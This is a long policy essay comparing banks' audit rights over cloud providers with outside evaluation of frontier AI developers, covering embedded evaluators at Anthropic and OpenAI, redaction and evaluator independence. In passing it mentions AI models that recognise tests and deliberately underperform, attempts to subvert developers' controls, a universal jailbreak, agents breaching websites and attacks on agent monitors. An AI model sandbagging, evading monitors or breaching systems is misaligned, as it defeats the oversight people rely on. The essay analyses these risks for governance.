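Testing the deterrent effect is harder. Comparing what a cloud company tells customers with and without the full clause may not reveal it, because AWS says it runs its services the same way for everyone, so both groups may receive the same improved documents. A better test would compare providers that have many bank customers with similar providers that have few, before and after DORA made the clause compulsory in January 2025. If the right has an effect even when unused, providers with many bank customers should have started to disclose more, such as measured restart times and full lists of subcontractors.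 If both kinds of provider changed equally, something else was probably responsible.

To learn whether audits improve controls, supervisors would need to know the number of serious findings and how long each provider took to fix them. They could also review earlier audit reports after every major outage. If auditors had reported the cause and the provider had not fixed it, the banks need more leverage. If the auditors never examined that part of the system, the scope was too narrow. If they examined it and missed the problem, they needed more skill or more time. DORA's overseers already have the power to collect this evidence, so they could analyze it confidentially and publish only the totals.

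In 2025 the ECB developed a framework for judging whether its supervision works. The ECB acknowledges that the effects may not show up in statistics or may arrive late, and that apparent effects may have other causes, so it expects supervisors to decide in advance what should change and how they will measure it. It is planning a round of inspections on third-party risk and a study of whether banks could cope with a disruption at a major cloud company, and both would be good places to start using the framework.

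## Whether an AI developer can be treated like a cloud provider

Even a perfect record of cloud audits would not show that the same rights would work on a company that trains AI models. The case for copying them is an argument by analogy, with five premises:

1. People outside a company depend on its private system and cannot inspect it.
2. The company has reasons to limit inspection.
3. Outsiders could inspect the system safely and at a reasonable cost.
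4. Someone has the leverage to require an inspection.
5. An inspection could answer the question the outsiders are asking.

If all five are as true of developers as of cloud companies, outsiders should have much the same audit right over both.

### Who is exposed

A bank that depends on a cloud company chose to do so and signed a contract. An outage mostly hurts the bank and its customers, whose interests the bank's supervisor already has a duty to protect.

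Some users depend on frontier models in much the same way. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines a national payments operator that uses a vendor's model, hosted in a foreign-run cloud, to sort disputed transactions. The regulator expects the operator to validate and monitor the model. Failures could range from one wrongly held payment to disrupted settlement between banks. The analogy is close because all of these failures would reach the public through a company that the regulator already supervises.

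It is much looser for people who buy nothing from the developer. Goyal and colleagues note that autonomous OpenAI agents breached Australian government websites as well as Hugging Face. Neither victim had to be a customer to be harmed. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use their most dangerous systems only inside the company, so harm can also arise before there is a product. Customers' audit rights cover services they have bought, so nobody would have a customer's right to audit such a system. The premise holds for AI, but many of the people at risk have no contract with the developer, even indirectly.

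### Why companies restrict inspection

Cloud companies worry about exposing other customers' data and files that would help an attacker. AI developers share these worries and have others. According to Goyal and colleagues, even ordinary customer access can let outsiders extract training data or train a cheaper model to imitate the original. A developer can therefore reasonably hesitate to give testers deeper access.

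Some reasons for refusing access are less respectable. Developers compete for market position while judging whether their own models are safe to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their reviews or sign off early. An outsider who is refused access can't easily tell which kind of reason the developer has.

AI developers' voluntary commitments have left large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared what companies promised in their safety policies. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that a required safety meeting took place without assessing whether the decision made there was sensible. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its own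 policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside experts without committing to an independent audit. As with cloud companies, developers' reluctance to grant outside access is a good reason to make that access enforceable.

### Safety and cost

If a cloud inspection leaks secrets, the provider can change its passwords, replace its encryption keys and fix the weaknesses the leak revealed. But a developer cannot recall copied weights, so even a small chance of a leak is a strong argument against giving inspectors their own copy. The risk is a much weaker argument against inspection at the developer's offices, where the weights stay on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

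Pooling audits saves cloud companies a lot of work, but it is riskier for AI developers. A single body that tested every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

Money is less of a problem. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) roughly estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might take hundreds of public employees. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year. Three hundred of them would cost $300 million a year, less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion budget of FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers (Thomas, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*,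 2026). An industry that spends billions on computing could afford that, but few public pay scales would allow such salaries.

The speed of AI development is a harder problem. The pooled audit of AWS in 2024 took most of a year, and a developer may replace its main model more than once in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals, and conduct a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the rest continuously. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held. Inspection looks feasible on those terms, but a developer could not rely on an annual certificate as a cloud company does.

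### The missing licensed customer

The Dutch central bank got its examination rights because Microsoft wanted to sell to Dutch financial firms. AI developers also want to sell to banks, but they sell to hospitals, software companies, schools and millions of individuals too.

Cloud companies don't rely mainly on banks for revenue either, so the size of the banks' business cannot fully explain the difference between them and AI developers. It matters more that bank supervisors wanted to inspect the service the banks were buying. If banks provided 5% of a developer's revenue, the developer might well accept an audit of the servers that answer the banks' requests rather than lose that revenue, since the audit would be a small concession. It is unlikely to let auditors examine its research on unreleased models, which it may value more than all its banking business.

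American supervisors are not fully using even the leverage they have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the federal banking agencies' latest guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that can act with some independence) because both are new and changing quickly. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to include both, arguing that banks now have no rulebook for the systems they understand least. Banks' general outsourcing duties still apply to their use of these systems.

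The leverage premise fails for AI developers unless something takes the place of the licensed customer, and developers' promises are a poor replacement. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### What an inspection can find out

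Most questions in a cloud audit concern controls and continuity, and auditors can usually settle them with records and a well-run test. Some questions about AI are similar, such as who can copy the weights, whether staff followed the company's testing procedure, and whether the released model is the one they tested. Auditors could answer these with methods they already use on cloud companies.

Evaluators also test what a model can do. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. Outside tests do find serious problems. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

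The hardest questions are about what a model is disposed to do when it has the choice. If it behaves well in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so a model that carries out ten million tasks a day could misbehave in 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a backup generator, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

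The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

Inspection is still useful despite these limits. Financial auditors do not guarantee that a company is free of fraud either, although the public often thinks they do. But the fifth premise is only partly true of AI. Inspectors with an audit right would get good answers about controls, useful but incomplete ones about abilities, and weak ones about dispositions.

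### Four financial models

Finance has other ways of inspecting private companies, and each makes its own assumptions about leverage and expertise.

| Model | Source of leverage | Who needs the expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing audit rights | The provider's wish to sell to licensed firms | The customers' auditors |
| Continuous supervision | A licence or a statute | Public examiners |
| Industry self-regulation | A law that makes membership compulsory | The industry body's staff, and enough officials to oversee them |
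| Statutory company audit | A law that requires audited accounts, for instance from companies that sell shares to the public | Private auditors working to agreed standards |

Authorities supervise the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight biggest American banking groups. These examiners read a bank's internal reports as they appear, meet its managers and follow up anything that looks odd. This approach suits frontier AI, an industry with few companies and fast-changing products, and examiners could look at a model before it goes on sale.

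Stein and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, companies' claims were costly to check, the risks were uncertain and third parties could be badly hurt. Frontier AI fits all four conditions, so the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box testing, while private auditors handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight. The study shows who does the auditing in each industry, but it does not measure how well the auditing works.

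Relying on public examiners creates political risk as well as the pay problem. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could then press an AI regulator to be lenient with one developer or to punish another.

FINRA, the main example of self-regulation, writes rules for the more than 3,000 stockbroking firms that must belong to it, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it. The Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first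 voluntarily. Thomas would also have examiners test models that a developer uses only internally, which customers' audit rights don't cover.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, doubts that a private body could keep so much power. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, but it greatly expanded the SEC's control over them in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. These safeguards are each reasonable, but they bring back some of the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Frazier would instead create several specialist bodies, each under an existing agency, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks, and keep decisions such as blocking a release under government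 control.

Gadinis prefers the model of company audit, in which private auditors check each company against a written standard. According to NTIA, a federal agency for communications policy, the SEC recognises US accounting standards from a private non-profit board that meets criteria set by law. The international equivalent began in 1973. By Gadinis's account, the accounting profession ran it until 2001, when it became independent under pressure from the SEC. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. This history is encouraging because the international board did become independent, but that took 28 years, and AI models change within months.

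AI auditors would also have fewer agreed concepts to apply than financial auditors do. Langenbucher observes in *AI Gatekeepers* that researchers have not agreed on what basic terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean, whereas accounting principles are well established. New audit firms have no reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to certify leniently. Established firms can fail too, as they did at Enron and Wirecard, so if the law required audits of developers, someone would need to inspect the auditors.

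### The capture objection

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The danger is most obvious in self-regulation, where companies help write their own rules. An AI version of FINRA might have only a dozen members, as Thomas acknowledges, each with far more political influence than a typical stockbroker. In an essay on financial crises for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) accepts a limited role for such a body but warns against a system that entrenches a few incumbents.

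Thomas replies that independent members would hold a majority on the board, as they do at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the supervising agency could impose its own. Thomas also argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, that each wants its rivals examined, and that compliance would cost too little compared with computing to keep newcomers out.

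The agency's power to step in is the best of these replies because it does not rely on the industry's goodwill. But the agency would need experts who could recognise a bad rule, and self-regulation was supposed to reduce that need. The point about rivalry is weaker because every developer knows it will be examined too, so all twelve may prefer gentle examinations. An independent majority helps only while its members stay independent, and the Council on Foreign Relations article notes concerns that public members' interests can shift over time.

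Thomas also says, correctly, that every form of regulation risks capture. Examiners who spend years at one bank may adopt its outlook or hope for a job there, so supervisors rotate them and impose waiting periods before they can join a bank they examined. Outsourcing audit rights are probably less prone to capture, because a bank that audits its provider leniently puts its own payments at risk. But the bank has no such incentive to investigate risks to other people.

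### Substitutes for the licensed customer

Outsiders are exposed to risk from AI systems, and the owners are reluctant to let them inspect those systems. Both are at least as clear in AI as in cloud computing. Inspection can be safe and affordable if the model weights stay where they are, and inspectors can learn enough to make it worthwhile. Outsiders mainly lack leverage over developers, which could come from procurement, insurance, cloud contracts or statute.

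Government procurement is the closest match to the banking method. A government that buys AI for its hospitals or armed forces can refuse to deal with a developer that won't accept an audit. It also has reason to ask about the whole company, because it has to protect people who never use the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing, and Thomas suggests that the American government could introduce them before Congress passes a law. A developer could still avoid the audit by giving up government work.

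Insurers could require an audit before they offer cover, but they are poorly suited to handling catastrophes. Thomas reports that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single airliner. Cyber insurers took decades to improve their customers' security, mainly through basic measures such as prompt software updates. A developer also has little reason to insure against damage so large that it would go bankrupt anyway. Insurance may do more to encourage audits of everyday failures.

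Cloud contracts could reach further, because many developers rent the computers on which they train their models. A cloud company could insist on an audit before a large training run, when the model has no customers. It has little incentive to do this on its own, since some cloud companies develop frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do, but a law could require it. Thomas proposes barring cloud companies from offering foreign models that the industry body has not certified. Cloud companies would then impose the regulator's requirements on developers, as banks impose their supervisor's requirements on suppliers.

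Only a statute can force audits on a developer that has no customers, or on one that would rather lose a contract than admit inspectors. A statute could also require audits on behalf of people who have no dealings with the developer.

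## Agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators

A developer can also give outsiders access voluntarily. For several years, developers mainly had them run short tests on models that were about to be released. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. The agreement between developer and evaluator serves the same purpose as a bank's audit clause, but if a developer refuses to sign one, no supervisor will stop anyone from buying its models.

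### From short tests to longer visits

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it let outside testers try early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model before releasing it in 2025. The testers included the American and British AI safety institutes, Apollo Research and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR had little time with o3 compared with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage its risks.

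*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with these testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish any research. The contracts classed as confidential whatever a tester produced with an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the agreement, so a tester who found the terms too restrictive could not freely disclose them to the public. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish reports.

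Later visits were longer and gave evaluators more access. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developer approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. METR planned to repeat this periodically instead of waiting for new releases, which makes sense if a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside can use it.

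### Six days after the Hugging Face break-in

The outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in that Goyal and colleagues describe was brief. Three researchers had six days, which amounts to 18 person-days, or about two and a half for each of the seven agreed questions.

The fixed list of questions probably limited the researchers more than the short time did. Accident investigators usually learn what to ask as they examine the evidence. If the researchers had found signs in the logs that the agents first tried to enter another company's systems, and none of the seven questions concerned other targets, they would have had no agreed basis for investigating further. They also had no access to the main model involved, so they could study what it had done but could not test whether it would do the same in a similar situation.

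Under DORA, an overseer investigating a critical provider would not need the provider's agreement on what to ask. A bank's own auditors have less freedom, but they may still follow a lead from one log entry to the next.

### The September promises

Details of the attack alarmed the industry, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more than six days and seven questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry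 it won't be enough* (2026).

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that developers should have time to fix what assessors find before it is published. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to make repairs, because a published weakness is most dangerous before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that nobody can exploit, such as the discovery that a company never ran a safety test.

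Both companies also made commitments under that month's voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Employee-like access is a demanding standard, but a company could arguably keep this pledge by hiring one evaluator and showing it very little.

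When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz, a commentator, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's stronger commitment.

### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's four pilots

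Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with company hardware and desks in its offices, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the same article. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

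OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different subject:

- Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or its developer's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when the company uses its own models and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
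- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run METR sets its own priorities. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, and it is certainly the least like an audit.

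Anthropic's arrangement with METR had already led to a published assessment by then. The table compares the terms of that arrangement and of two OpenAI pilots with what European rules require in a bank's contract for a critical function.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Bank and its provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks | As long as the contract runs |
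| Staff | About 2.5 full-time | Six | No number given | The bank chooses |
| Material | Internal benchmark scores, training metrics, private risk report | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Premises, records and systems relevant to the service |
| Further access | Anthropic can decline | Within agreed limits | OpenAI decides | The bank is entitled to what it needs to monitor the service |
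| Employees | About 15 interviews | Pre-approved employees | No interview right mentioned | Provider must cooperate with inspections |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None required, but findings stay private |
| Disclosing limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the bank's supervisor |

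The amount of work varies widely. The Hugging Face investigation comes to 18 person-days and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic to about 140. Apollo's pilot could reach about 500 if all six people work on it full-time.

All three evaluators have the right to tell the public how the developer restricted them. Apollo calls these its "meta-transparency" rights. They are the clearest improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential. The rights make it harder for a developer to advertise an independent review while hiding the conditions, but they do not give an evaluator any more evidence.

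### Transluce's six weeks, clause by clause

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the pilot's terms on 13 November, before the work began. To see how those terms fit together, suppose Transluce suspects that one of OpenAI's deception tests gives reassuring results because models recognise it as a test.

Transluce's staff have six weeks, from early December to mid-January, including the holidays. A bank can audit a provider one year and return the next to check whether it fixed the problems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, but they have not finalised the details, so Transluce cannot be sure of a second evaluation.

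OpenAI must approve every embedded staff member in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A cloud company has no formal veto over a bank's auditors. Some screening is easy to defend when visitors will see unreleased models, and a cloud company is also unlikely to let an unidentified auditor into a server room. But a company might use security as a pretext to reject a well-qualified critic.

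Once inside, the team can question a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It can also study selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documentation, in which OpenAI explains why it considers a model safe enough. In the invented case, Transluce would compare how the models reason during the suspect test with how they reason elsewhere in the transcripts. It could also run some of its own tests on the same models. But Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

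Suppose the transcripts point to another test that OpenAI did not select. Transluce can ask to see it, but OpenAI decides whether to allow that. A bank in the same position could insist on seeing it or on getting similar assurance another way. Transluce's protection is that it will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Publicity may be more effective than it sounds, given how hard it is for a bank to carry out its own threat to leave a provider.

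The published terms give Transluce no right to interview employees, while Apollo has that right with conditions. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Attestation guards against publishing a mistaken remark from someone who knew only part of the story. But an employee with a serious worry will know that OpenAI will hear about the conversation, and may decide not to have it. DORA's examiners can interview anyone who consents, and the company being examined has no right to approve whom they interview.

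If Transluce thinks OpenAI has wrongly refused access or asked for too many redactions, it first complains to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but every stage is within OpenAI's own structure. By contrast, a bank that cannot resolve a dispute with its provider's executives can turn to its supervisor, which has its own right to enter the provider's premises.

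Transluce has editorial control of the final report, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI receives the report early and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce may say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The second limit could change what readers conclude from a report. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's test finds deception in 1% of conversations with a released model and 1% with an internal one, while Transluce's own method finds 2% for the released model and 9% for the internal one. Transluce could publish the 2%, subject to any redactions, but not the 9%, so readers would conclude that OpenAI's test slightly understates the problem. Transluce could say that its agreement barred results on internal models, but adding that the internal model did much worse would arguably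 disclose such a result. The omission would matter because a developer's newest and most capable models are often internal-only, and its own staff may already rely on them.

The committee would see the 9%, since it receives the complete, unredacted findings. This clause is valuable because it prevents OpenAI's managers from keeping bad news from the people who oversee them. But the full report goes only to the overseers of the company under examination, whereas a bank that finds a hidden weakness at its provider is the customer, and its supervisor can demand the same report. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

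### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence of how redaction works in practice. METR wanted to know how much the use of AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This information is almost all in developers' own files, because the public cannot see which models a developer's staff use or how much computing power goes into training.

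METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced employee-like access. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and besides the interviews they studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the company's use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

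METR published its main conclusion freely. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

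Readers who want to check the conclusion must rely mainly on benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The published numbers are consistent with almost anything between a slight acceleration and a threefold one, so METR's confidence in "about twice" must rest partly on evidence it could not publish.

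This matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another team might have read the same files differently, but no other outside team can check. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR acknowledged, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

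Anthropic's right to redact did not keep awkward conclusions out of METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. In the public version of the risk report, dated August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which, by Brinsa's account, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. One indicator in the private report implied 1.97. METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let all of this appear. An evaluator with only the public report would not have known that the company was so close to its threshold.

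### Trade secrets, security and rivals

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, because it is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and share reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

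The argument for confidentiality is stronger for AI than for cloud computing. If a cloud company's method for restarting servers leaked, its rivals would have fewer outages, whereas a leak of Anthropic's method for speeding up AI research might let its rivals speed up too, which is the risk METR was measuring. So some of the people who most want outside scrutiny also have a reason not to want everything published.

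The same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a record of how much work AI agents did in building the next model would help a competitor and be close to the best possible evidence about acceleration. Even a company that redacts only trade secrets may remove most of what a reader needs.

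*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, some weeks before METR's assessment appeared. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. People can trust a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing the files because accountants have agreed on how to reach one. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and they need to see one another's evidence so that they can criticise it. This argument seems right, but it applies most strongly to questions on which evaluators disagree, and is a weaker reason to publish, say, the exact amount of computing behind a model whose test results everyone accepts.

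The developers' second concern is security, and it has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them and probably has a much smaller security team than any one of them. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines reduces this risk without reducing what they can see, so security is a better argument for on-site work than for narrow access.

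According to Reuters, the companies also fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban on simultaneous work does little harm if it applies to individuals, since METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, the few with the necessary skills would have to choose one company, and nobody could compare the two from the inside. Having employees watch is more damaging, because an observer, like the Amazon employee who sat with the Federal Reserve's examiners in 2019, learns which files interest the evaluators, and employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague. OpenAI's November protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off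 periods, which address the same worry after the visit instead of during it.

None of these reasons fully explains the limits on contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that they have access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The two accounts are compatible, since an evaluator may have excellent access to the models and still not hear from the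 engineer who knows which test the staff distrust.

### How bank supervisors keep findings secret

Bank supervision is much more secretive than any of these agreements, which might seem to support the developers. Under EU banking law, supervisors may generally disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks. In the United States, a bank ordinarily needs its supervisor's permission to publish its own examination report. The public learned far more about Anthropic from METR in one day than it has learned about AWS from years of pooled bank audits.

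Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential partly because a published report of weak controls could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which could ruin a bank that would otherwise have fixed the problem. This reason doesn't apply to AI developers, which have no depositors. Bankers may also be franker with examiners who keep findings confidential, and this reason does apply to developers, since engineers will probably show an evaluator more if they don't expect to read about it in the news.

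But a bank's supervisor can see the findings that secrecy hides from the public. The public has to trust the supervisor's judgement, as it has to trust METR's, but the supervisor can act on what it knows. If an examiner reads an alarming file, the examiner's agency can demand more documents, order the bank to fix the fault and penalise it if it doesn't, without first persuading the public that the file is alarming.

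METR has no such powers. It could publish its conclusion that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast, but it could not show readers the missing evidence, order Anthropic to slow down or require the company to run another experiment. In this respect an evaluator resembles a bank's outside auditor working without the authority of the bank or its supervisor.

A legislature could fill part of the gap without making anything public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that Congress should want to see the full version, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Confidentiality terms need not prevent this. One contract excerpt that OpenAI published in 2025 allows disclosures required by law or a court order, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Under such a clause,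 an evaluator could disclose its findings when legally required to, but could not take them to a regulator voluntarily.

Transluce's terms provide for a public report and an unredacted copy for the OpenAI Foundation's committee. They mention no copy for any public authority.

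## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI picked its four embedded evaluators itself, and Anthropic picked METR. Evaluators chosen this way may do excellent work, but the developer has several ways to influence them. An evaluator's independence has four parts:

- appointment, meaning who chooses the evaluator and can replace it with a more lenient one
- payment, meaning who funds the evaluator and could stop after an unwelcome finding
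- future access, meaning whether the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to come back next year
- personal ties, meaning whether the evaluator's staff have worked for the developer, hope to, or are close to people who do.

### Who holds these powers in finance

A bank that audits its cloud provider chooses and pays the auditors, and its contract lets them return. Banks that pool their audits do the same jointly. The auditors may have friends at the provider, but each bank has good reason to watch for this because its own payments are at risk.

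British supervisors with doubts about a firm can also order a skilled-person review under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. An outside expert, often an accounting or consulting firm, writes the report. The supervisor either appoints the expert or approves the firm's choice, and the firm under review pays. Critical providers in the EU also pay for their oversight, through fees, but have no say in who examines them.

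| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who decides on a return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own audit | Bank | Bank | Bank, under its contract |
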